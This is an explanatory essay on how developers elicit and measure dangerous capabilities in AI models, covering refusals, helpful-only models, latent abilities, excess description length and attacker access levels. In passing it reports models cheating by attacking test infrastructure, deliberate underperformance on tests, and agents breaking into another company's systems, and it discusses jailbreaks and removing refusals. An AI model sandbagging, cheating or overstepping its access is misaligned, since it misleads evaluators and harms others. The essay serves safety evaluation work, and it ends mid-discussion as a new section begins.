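# Worst-case elicitation in dangerous-capability evaluations and the problem of latent abilities

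## Why a model's failure proves less than its success

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or coaching a novice through the laboratory steps of making a pathogen. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and can now also write and run programs and work for hours with software tools. Developers test their strongest models this way before release. Specialist firms and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run further tests, and the results help determine who may use a model and with what safeguards.

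*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, set out an early framework for this work. It covered harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or political disruption of similar gravity. It listed nine abilities to test for, including offensive hacking, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (escaping a controlled environment and keeping copies running elsewhere). As a rule of thumb, it proposed that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it acted against its developer's intentions.

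Little testing of this kind existed at the time. The evaluation group ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation, and OpenAI's testers had tried GPT-4 on hacking and on buying certain chemicals. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, recounts that Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy later that year and that Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models in five areas of risk in 2024.

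### From a threat to a decision

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual order of steps. An invented example illustrates it.

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help people attack hospitals. Its security staff start with a threat model, a description of who might do what harm and how. In theirs, a three-person ransomware group can buy stolen passwords but does not know how to get from one infected office computer to the servers that hold patient records. That missing skill is the bottleneck, and the staff want to know whether the new model would supply it.

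They cannot try this on a real hospital, so they build a proxy task, a safer task whose result stands in for the result of the dangerous one. The proxy task has forty simulated office networks, each with planted weaknesses and a secret string on the last server. The model solves a network if it retrieves the string.

The staff then turn to elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computation or training to get the model's best performance. A language model by itself only produces text, so they connect it to a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. They write instructions and set a budget of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Then they run the version meant for customers once on each of the forty networks, and it solves four.

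The developer's own rules require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold set in advance, here twenty networks. Those safeguards would restrict the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers and add monitoring. The model's score of four is far below the threshold, so the developer releases it with the ordinary safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum also describes two other kinds of assessment. In the cheaper one, the developer shows that a new model scores below an older model that it has already judged safe enough. In the more expensive one, novices work through a long stretch of a simulated attack with and without the model's help. Developers can also use comparison with a stronger model to help choose safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic found its Claude Sonnet 5 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than its Mythos 5, and gave it safeguards similar to those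 of two earlier models.

### Reading the thirty-six failures

Someone should read the transcripts before anyone acts on a score of four out of forty. Suppose they show that the model refused to take part in eleven of the failed runs and ran out of tokens while still making progress in nine. In another six, the scaffold cut off the output of a scanning tool, so the model never saw the vulnerable machine. Only the remaining ten failures look like a lack of skill, and the model might have succeeded in some of those with a better prompt.

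So the staff repair the tool, triple the budget, allow ten attempts per network and switch to a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained not to refuse requests. The model now solves seventeen of the forty at least once. Evaluators call this score pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, and it depends heavily on k. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If it solves a task one time in twenty, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. The higher figure is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked.

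Seventeen is still below twenty, though no longer comfortably. Nothing about the model's underlying skill at hacking changed between the two rounds.

The four early successes need much less interpretation. One clean run is enough to show that the model can do the task under at least one combination of prompt, tools, budget and training. To infer from failure that the model lacks the ability, an evaluator must make a claim about every combination that matters after trying only a handful. If *S(e)* is the model's expected score under a set-up *e*, its capability can be defined as the largest value of *S(e)* over all the set-ups open to the people of concern. Sampling error aside, any measured score is then a lower bound on that maximum. Treating it as an upper bound as well requires a further argument that the untried set-ups would do no better.

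Some of those set-ups involve changing the model itself. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts, which makes the behaviour behind them more likely. Both usually require the developer's cooperation unless the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published its numerical parameters so that anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. Outsiders can then also train away its refusals.

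A success can overstate a model's ability if it isn't clean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety tests of the model, warns that this score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

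A clean success also shows ability only on the proxy task. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, gives a biological example. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work. The protocol study therefore showed a real ability, but only at writing protocols.

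Astra's tests show several other reasons to doubt a failure. In one test, OpenAI's experts had the model attack a widely used browser with the help of up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. The model produced its first working attack after 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some production defences, and took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. An evaluator who stopped after one day would have recorded a failure. The security firm Irregular tested the same model with its own tasks and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both the targets and the set-ups differed, so the different results can't be attributed to elicitation alone, but Irregular's result could not have settled what the model was able to do.

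The effect of refusals on scores is easier to measure. On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge with 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI used as an indicative threshold. Counting every refusal or evasive answer as correct raised the score from 38 questions to 54, or 90%. The model would probably have got some of those 16 questions wrong, but leaving them out gives 38 of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. The 86% figure is a fair estimate of the model's ability only if the 16 questions were no harder than the rest, which may be false.

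A model can score zero on a capability test by refusing every task, and such a score doesn't show what the model could do. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026) reports a comparison on a benchmark of known flaws in programs such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. Astra refused every task with its safeguards on, while GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security work, completed 95%. Some of the gap probably comes from the extra training, because GPT-6 Cyber also beat Astra on most cyber tasks when OpenAI counted only those that Astra had attempted, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

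### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Researchers distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do. A refusal is a matter of propensity. Shevlane and colleagues built their framework on this distinction, with dangerous-capability evaluations to test capability and "alignment evaluations" to test propensity. Evaluators can easily mistake one kind of test for the other.

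OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a trap in which evaluators gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra was the stronger hacker by a wide margin, so the trap measured the models' inclination to cheat rather than their hacking ability.

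Developers build helpful-only models largely to distinguish refusal from inability. In July 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused, so its response didn't show whether it had the ability. The helpful-only version tried, and stayed well below the level an autonomous campaign would need. In September the helpful-only version of a later model, Mythos 5.1, scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation.

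Worst-case elicitation concerns what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Refusals are themselves a safeguard, and a user may talk a model out of refusing or train the refusals away. To decide how strong its safeguards must be, a developer therefore has to know what the model can do when it complies. The model's tendencies matter to the measurement only because it might underperform on purpose during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear less capable than it is.

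### One system card, two kinds of evidence

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a High and a Critical threshold for each area it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out, based on preliminary results, that Astra had reached Critical. By 1 September, after further benchmarks and the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that threshold.

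In response to that finding, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It encrypted the stored copies of the model, isolated the environments where it ran, and monitored its work closely enough that it could stop the model. At release, a small group of testers got first access to the model's advanced cyber abilities. Some of these measures were also a response to an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face.

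The biological part of the same system card rests on the opposite kind of evidence. Critical there means, in part, that a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI used four proxy tasks, all requiring predictions about proteins or viruses, and reported helpful-only results where refusals might interfere. Astra missed all four thresholds:

| Proxy task | Best reported Astra score | Indicative threshold |
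|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a viral shell used in gene therapy | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effect of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Joint evolution of a bacterial virus and its host's DNA (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI concluded that Astra need not count as Critical in biology and kept the High-level safeguards in place. That conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI also states that its evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities", and that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more. A higher true ability would only confirm the cyber finding, but it could overturn the biological one, and on the first task the model was not far from the threshold. Switching to a helpful-only model does not remove the problem, because a model without refusals does not automatically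 give better elicitation. On the protein task, that version scored 0.35, below the ordinary model's 0.40.

Anyone who bases a decision on a model's failures faces three questions. The first is how to distinguish a latent ability, which the model has but does not show, from one that further training would have to create. The second is whose effort the test should match, since a lone novice, a criminal group and a state would get very different things out of the same model. The third is whether failure despite a serious effort by evaluators shows any limit on what other people could get from the model.

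## Latent abilities and absent ones

A latent ability is one that a model does not show under ordinary prompting but does show after a small intervention, such as a better prompt or a little fine-tuning. An absent ability is one the model would first have to learn. The model fails an ordinary test in either case, but someone with a few examples and a modest budget might bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching an absent one usually takes far more data. The two are hard to tell apart mostly because it is hard to say what counts as a small intervention.

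The idea that someone can have an ability without showing it is much older than language models. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says. People who know a language's grammar still lose their way in long sentences and make slips when they are tired. Psychologists apply the distinction to other abilities too. A four-year-old may fail a counting test because she misunderstood the question, then pass once the psychologist rewords it.

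In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) applied the distinction to language models. A model's score can change a great deal with the prompt, the rule for picking each next token from the model's probabilities, and even the way the software splits text into tokens. Because the parameters stay the same, Harding and Sharadin treat only the expression of the ability as having changed.

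They think most researchers already assume, usually without saying so, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions (prompts, tools, sampling settings). This is close to defining capability as the best score over all set-ups. They object that this definition counts coincidences as capabilities. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right sum without adding anything. Real tests have the same problem. The language model BERT did well on tests of logical inference largely through shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples that researchers built to defeat those shortcuts.

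Harding and Sharadin therefore add a requirement about attempts. In their account, a model has an ability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever an attempt at the task is the best explanation of its output. Evaluators can check for an attempt by changing the input. For example, if a model is really adding 23 to another number, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign.

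This account is useful for dangerous-capability evaluations because it doesn't treat a refusal as an attempt, so an evaluator discards refusals instead of counting them as failures. Astra's laboratory-knowledge score, for example, excluded its refusals. Harding and Sharadin caution that the more outputs an evaluator discards, the less reliable the conclusion from the rest, and this applies to Astra's score too.

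Fine-tuning is hard to place in this account. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and parameters, so changing the parameters, strictly speaking, makes a different model. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction, calling an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out and absent if the model needs explicit training. Steering means adding chosen numbers to the model's internal activations while it runs.

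Their own experiment shows why it is hard to separate latent abilities from absent ones. They recorded how Qwen1.5-14B's activations differ when it reasons step by step and when it does not. They then translated that difference into the activations of a smaller model, Qwen1.5-7B, and added it at every layer. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 8.0% to 20.1%. This was slightly above the 18.2% scored by the developer's instruction-trained version when prompted to reason step by step. No parameter changed, so the ability counts as latent. But the added numbers came from a second model that already reasoned this way, and adding fixed numbers to activations does much the same thing as training a small set of parameters. It would be odd if one method revealed an old ability and the other created a new one. How much the intervention added to the model matters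 more than which method added it.

### How much training is too much

An alternative definition calls an ability latent if the model could have it after some training, but this covers nearly everything unless the definition limits the training. For example, enough training turns a large untrained network with random parameters into the finished model, so every ability of the finished model would count as latent in the random network.

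Counting training examples gives only a crude limit, because a thousand near-copies of one example add little to the first. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting bits instead. Its measure, excess description length (EDL), estimates the amount of information a model absorbed from its training examples that also helps it on new ones.

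It rests on a link between prediction and compression. Suppose a model gives probability *p* to the correct answer before seeing it. Its loss on that example is −log₂ *p*, which is also the number of bits needed to transmit the answer using the shortest code based on the model's predictions. If the model gives the answer a 50% chance, transmitting it takes 1 bit, and if the model gives it a 93% chance, about 0.1 bits.

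Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model, the same training program and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer in the shortest code the model allows, and both of them train their copies on it. The copies are still identical, so she can encode the second answer with the updated model, and they repeat this for the rest of the list. By the end Bob has the trained model, although Alice never sent him a parameter. The total length of her messages is the sum of the model's losses on the answers, each measured before the model trained on that answer.

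Some of those bits taught the model nothing general, because the answers contain noise or detail that even the trained model cannot predict. EDL subtracts them:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ′)

The sum runs over the *n* training examples. In each term, xᵢ is a question, yᵢ its correct answer, and θᵢ₋₁ the model's parameters after training on the previous *i* − 1 examples, so ℓ is the loss on an example just before the model trains on it. The final parameters are θ′, and L(θ′) is the final model's average loss on held-out test examples. The trainer may go through the data many times, but the sum includes only losses from the first pass.

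An example with 100 binary labels illustrates the measure. Suppose the model starts by guessing, at a loss of 1 bit per label, and ends with a test loss of 0.1 bits.

| What happens to the loss | Sum of first-pass losses | 100 × final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops to 0.1 after one example | 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 bits | 10 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.1 | 100 × 0.55 = 55 bits | 10 bits | 45 bits |
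| Never falls | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits |

The models in the top two rows both improve from the same low accuracy to the same high accuracy during training, but the second absorbs fifty times as many bits as the first. This suggests that a single example showed the first model which of its existing skills to use, while the second had to learn the skill from the data.

Pure noise belongs in the bottom row. If coin flips decided the labels, training would not help predict new ones. Alice would have to send all 100 bits, and encoding each new label with the final model would still take 1 bit, so EDL would be zero. This would be true even if the model had memorised the whole training set.

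Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative in expectation if the training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution and training is what they call population-monotonic, meaning that no update raises, on average, the model's loss over the whole population of such examples. Each training label is new to the model when it arrives, so the model's expected loss on it equals its current population loss. If training is population-monotonic, that loss is on average at least as high as the final model's. The expected EDL is the sum of these differences in loss, so it cannot be negative. Training in small steps and stopping before the model overfits should usually keep training population-monotonic. If the steps are too large, or training lasts so long that the model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones, the condition can fail, and then even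 the expected EDL may be negative. EDL can also fall below zero by chance in a single run.

A binary label can take more than 1 bit to encode if the model considered it unlikely. Suppose eight rules are equally likely, and only one of them gives "yes" to a certain question. The model then assigns "yes" a probability of one in eight, so encoding that answer takes 3 bits, and the answer eliminates the other seven rules. Donoway and colleagues think something like this happens in elicitation. A pretrained model given "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to show which sort of reply the user wants. They overstate this when they write that a label can carry more information about the rule than the label's own entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to encode it. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. The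 definition of EDL doesn't depend on that claim.

How EDL changes with dataset size is another clue. In the top row of the table, a second hundred examples would each add 0.1 bits and have 0.1 bits subtracted, so EDL would stay at 0.9 and EDL per example would halve. When training teaches a new ability, EDL per example can rise at first. Donoway and colleagues imagine a task of *K* separate facts, with each example showing one at random. In their model, EDL per example rises until about 1.79*K* examples and then declines. For 100 facts, the peak comes at around 179 examples, when the learner has seen about 83 of the facts. Real learning is less tidy because a model may learn the answer format early and the skill later, so they advise scoring only the answer itself.

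A latent ability can therefore be defined exactly, but only relative to a chosen model, test, level of success, training procedure and number of bits. The ability is latent if the model falls short of that level under ordinary prompting but the procedure gets it there with an EDL below the chosen number. If reaching that level takes more bits, the ability was absent and the training taught it. The theory doesn't set the number of bits, so "latent" is a matter of degree, with clear cases at either end.

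### Training a hundred parameters

Another way to keep an intervention small is to limit how many of the model's parameters training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, did this with randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As the number of trained parameters grew, the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model families and sizes, and extended to reasoning models.

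A hundred 32-bit parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 characters of plain text, which is far too little for a textbook. Whatever the improved model used to answer the questions must therefore have been almost entirely in the parameters that training did not change. This is strong evidence that small changes can unlock a large amount of existing ability.

The result is easy to overstate. "Up to 50%" describes only the best cases. Some of the gap may also come from format, since a model can know an answer but write it in a form that the grader rejects, and training a few parameters could plausibly fix that. Finding good values for a few parameters can still take a lot of data and computing time, so an attacker who has no training examples gains nothing from having only fifty numbers to change.

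It would also help to know how a model with no latent ability to elicit behaves under the same restriction. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) offers a rough comparison. It fine-tuned a very small pretrained language model, bert-tiny, to judge whether sentences from film reviews were favourable. The method trained a short list of numbers, which a random map converted into changes to all of the roughly 413,000 parameters. Training succeeded with about 1,800 to 2,600 numbers, or 0.43% to 0.62% of the full count. Two small networks that started from random parameters needed 14% to 32%. But the tasks, architectures and training budgets differed, and the paper warns against extending the result to large language models.

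An earlier paper, *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), also trained randomly chosen parameters and came close to full fine-tuning, but larger datasets needed more parameters. This fits the idea that the trained parameters must be able to store whatever is new in the data.

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) used EDL itself on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to perform at a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

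It is probably the companion paper whose experiments Donoway and colleagues preview. Those experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, which is named after a collection of simple children's stories and was presumably included because it had little to elicit. In one of two controls, the researchers shuffled the labels at random and EDL fell to nearly zero, so it was not just measuring the amount of training.

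The other control is more convincing because it changed whether the model had the relevant skill. The researchers first taught a model a component of the task, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured how much information the model needed for the task itself. That amount fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the shape seen in teaching to the shape seen in elicitation. If EDL reflected only how hard a task was, training on a component first would probably not change the curve's shape.

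The same experiments measured how much information a small set of trainable parameters could absorb before it did worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation and 1 bit or more in teaching. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which is fairly close to the teaching limit. Donoway and colleagues say their thresholds still lack a theoretical explanation.

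All of these models are much smaller than the ones developers test for dangerous capabilities, and the tasks are much simpler than a long attack on a network. The experiments show that the distinction between latent and absent abilities is real and measurable when researchers have plenty of labelled examples. They can't show how many of a frontier model's failures come from latent abilities and how many from absent ones.

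### Hard cases

Harding and Sharadin require reliable success before they credit a model with an ability, so solving a task once in a thousand attempts would not normally be enough. To show why, they imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given unlimited attempts, it would eventually write a working exploit, yet hardly anyone would say that it can hack. They allow that for some harmful abilities even a rare success may be a concern.

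But one success in a thousand is far from chance if the answer is a hundred-line program, which UNIFORM would not produce in the lifetime of the universe. The model already supplies nearly all the information needed to find the program. The rest is about 10 bits per problem, enough to pick one candidate out of a thousand. An attacker with an automatic checker can find a correct program by brute force, since about 4,600 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines capability as the targets a system can reach within stated budgets of work and input. By this definition, the model has the ability at a budget of 5,000 attempts but not at a budget of one. An attacker may not be able to make 5,000 attempts if each one takes a week in a laboratory.

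When a model uses tools, it can be unclear whose ability the evaluator has measured. A model that cannot multiply two twelve-digit numbers without tools may do it perfectly with a calculator. Harding and Sharadin count tools among the background conditions, so on their view the ability to multiply with a calculator belongs to the model. They make an exception for very elaborate scaffolds, which they would treat as creating a new model. *From Grind to Grasp* distinguishes what is stored in the system from assistance, which is a change in the input that reduces the work or improves the result without changing what is stored.

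An evaluator can test whether an ability comes from the model or its tool by giving the same tool to a much weaker model. If the weaker model does equally well with the same hacking software, for example, the software provides most of the ability. If it scores far lower, the stronger model was contributing something. A user who has both the model and the tool will get the result either way, but the source of the ability affects which of the two a developer should restrict.

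Some abilities consist of skills that a model has never combined. For example, a model may be able to find a weak login page and write a script that copies files, but never have done one after the other in a single attack. The experiment with multiplication suggests that a model that already has the components needs much less training to learn the whole. But knowing when to switch from one step to the next may itself be a skill that takes many examples to learn, so the combination is not necessarily latent. Evaluators have to measure how much training it takes.

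EDL can mislead here if the test is too broad. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that matters on only some inputs contributes to the average improvement in proportion to their share of the total. Suppose one question in a hundred requires the model to join the two skills, and training cuts the loss on those questions by 1 bit. The average loss falls by 0.01 bits. EDL would be tiny even if the model had to learn the joining step from nothing, and that step might be the bottleneck in the attack. A sensible test would include only tasks that need that step.

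A developer may filter documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data in the hope that the model never learns it. If a fact appeared only in those documents and can't be worked out from the rest, the ability to state it is absent, and no prompt will reliably retrieve it. But the model may still be able to derive a method that follows from ordinary chemistry or computer science. Consistent with this, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that gains from steering depended on what the model had learned in pre-training and were greater for abilities it already represented strongly.

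If a user then pastes the missing manual into the prompt, the model may complete the task. Under the definition that Balasubramanian and colleagues use, the ability would look latent because a prompt brought it out, even though the prompt contained the knowledge. EDL has the same gap because it counts only the information in the answers given the questions, which leaves out whatever a question already contains. *From Grind to Grasp* offers a better description, in which the manual is assistance and the model already had the skill to follow it. An evaluator should therefore record what the prompt contained before calling an ability latent.

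### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning poses the same problem on a larger scale. Developers commonly make a reasoning model by applying it to a pretrained model (the base model), using problems with checkable answers. This training raises scores, often by a lot. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether it creates reasoning ability or mostly brings out ability the base model already had.

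The usual test compares the base model and the trained model over many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains how to interpret the results. If the trained model is ahead with one attempt but the base model catches up when both have many, training has mainly made solutions the base model could already reach more likely. If the trained model solves problems that the base model never solves in the same number of attempts, training has expanded the range of problems the model can solve.

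Much of the evidence favours the view that such training elicits abilities a model already has. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the training made models find correct answers more efficiently without giving them fundamentally new patterns of reasoning. Standard training sometimes narrowed the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts.

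*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) includes a small experiment that shows how an evaluation can miss an ability a model has. It used 29 grade-school word problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong and the trained version got right when the base model always wrote its most probable next token. When the base model could also choose less probable tokens, it solved these problems on 23.5% of single attempts, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. An evaluator who used only the first method would have scored it zero on them. The sample is tiny, the problems are easy, and a correct final number can come from faulty steps, so the result is better evidence about short training on simple tasks than about reasoning in general.

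Steering experiments support the same reading. Balasubramanian and colleagues took a direction for mathematical reasoning from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and added it to the 14-billion-parameter base model. The base model's accuracy on the mathematics part of the AGIEval benchmark rose from 61.1% to 71.3%. The fully post-trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 67.8%. A direction from a smaller model could hardly have supplied all of that mathematical ability, so the larger model must have had much of it already.

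Limits are also likely because the model learns from its own successful attempts, and there is no success to reinforce on a problem it never solves. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that this family of algorithms makes no progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answers.

That condition is less restrictive than it sounds. Under ordinary sampling, a language model gives every token some probability above zero, so like UNIFORM it could in principle produce any answer. "Cannot" therefore has to mean "does not within a realistic number of attempts". The boundary can also move during training, because a model that gets better at moderately hard problems may begin to succeed occasionally at harder ones and then learn from those successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* aims to get past the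 limit with a curriculum, which usually means ordering problems so that easier ones prepare the model for harder ones.

Other work reports that the boundary does move. *Beyond the Black Box* describes 2025 research in which long training, with periodic resets of the model being trained, led models to strategies that were absent from the base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes that short training mostly stabilises the form of the answer and brings out existing ability, while sustained training can add modest reasoning gains. *Reward Modeling* also reports that distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, does raise the number of problems solved over many attempts. This would be expected if the stronger model's outputs contain something new.

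The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Short training on problems that the model sometimes solves seems to be elicitation, and the claim that longer training can never add anything seems too strong. It is harder to say how much longer training adds, partly because models may have seen the test problems during pre-training, and a memorized answer can look like a latent skill. EDL can't settle this yet, because Donoway and colleagues developed it for supervised fine-tuning, where every example comes with a correct answer, and left reinforcement learning to later work.

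### When the training fails

EDL is most informative after somebody has successfully trained the model on the task. To calculate it, an evaluator needs training examples with correct answers and a final model whose loss on new examples has fallen. Both are easy to get for arithmetic, but examples of a novel attack on a hardened network or a dangerous laboratory procedure may be scarce, secret or unsafe to collect.

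Suppose the evaluator does have 100 examples but trains the model with badly chosen settings, and the loss never changes. The EDL is then zero, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. Coin-flip labels also give zero, as would a model that had the ability and needed only a different training procedure, or one that lacked it and needed ten thousand examples instead of a hundred. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL depends on the training algorithm, and a learning rate ten times smaller can change the result. They list as an open question whether early trends in EDL could predict the best performance a model might reach.

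So a low EDL is good evidence that an ability was latent if training succeeded, but after failed training it is no evidence that the ability was absent. An evaluator can be sure that a failed run missed something only if they already know the model has the ability. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) knew this in *The Elicitation Game* because they had trained their models to reveal a hidden ability in response to a password.

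## The worst case an evaluator tries to match

Unlike researchers who have hidden an ability in a model, a developer testing a new model doesn't know how much there is to find, so it has to decide how hard to look. Developers often say they test for the worst case, but this means nothing until someone specifies who the actor is, what access they have to the model, and how much money and time they have. Without any limits, the worst case for even a weak model from 2019 is that somebody spends a billion dollars retraining it into a strong one.

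The actor, access, budget and period determine which set-ups an evaluator considers when looking for the model's best score. The result is the model's accessible capability, meaning what a specified actor could get from it with specified access, skill, money and time. One model has many accessible capabilities, and they can differ widely.

In the developer's second test, a helpful-only model with ten attempts per network solved seventeen of the forty networks. This set-up matched no particular attacker. It gave the ransomware group from the hospital example too much credit by using a model without refusals, which the group's members would have to get round, and too little by allowing only ten attempts when they might be able to make a hundred.

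### One model in four sets of hands

| Who | Access | What they can change | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice | Chat service | The wording of requests | Refuse, monitor, close the account |
| A skilled group | API, through which the group's own software sends requests | Prompts, tools, scaffold and number of attempts, and sometimes the model itself through hosted fine-tuning | Refuse, monitor, stop a task, close the account |
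| A state | Stolen weights (the model's parameters) | Everything, including further training | Almost nothing |
| Everyone | Published weights | Everything, for as long as copies exist | Nothing about existing copies |

Refusals hold the novice back more than anyone else. OpenAI built a benchmark to measure how often its models agreed to requests for things like exploit chains and ways around login checks. The standard GPT-5.6 completed 1.5% of the requests, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber, a related model for vetted security professionals, completed 95%. A novice who copies a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) from the internet might get the standard model to complete far more than 1.5%, so an evaluator should try published jailbreaks too.

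A skilled group with API access can write its own scaffold and run the model thousands of times, but the developer still monitors its use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when a safeguard flags one of Astra's actions, ChatGPT may ask the user to review it, while in the API the task stops. To match this group, an evaluator should leave the safeguards on and give skilled testers time to look for ways around them.

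Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 post by a developer that sells such a service, acknowledges that this makes worse misuse possible than ordinary API access does. The company can still monitor the customer and withdraw access, which keeps the risk below that of publishing the weights. A developer that offers hosted fine-tuning has to include fine-tuning in its tests, subject to whatever checks the service applies.

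None of those checks restrains a state that has stolen the weights. It can train away the refusals and then train the model on the task it cares about, perhaps with data the developer doesn't have, such as records of its own past intrusions. Its budget may approach the developer's. An evaluator who tests with prompts alone would learn very little about this case.

An open-weight release brings more attackers, and they differ in skill and resources. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes four kinds of people who might use the weights. Ordinary users run the model as released, with jailbreaks and other tools they find online. Skilled developers can do light fine-tuning on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced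 actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer.

These groups affect one another. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which an ordinary user can then download without having the skill or budget to make it. So an evaluator can't assess a release by considering only what a novice could do alone with the original file.

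### What people could do and what the model might do

The danger discussed so far comes from people who try to make a model behave dangerously. A model might also do so without anyone trying to make it, and an evaluator needs different evidence to rule that out. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, separates two purposes of elicitation along these lines.

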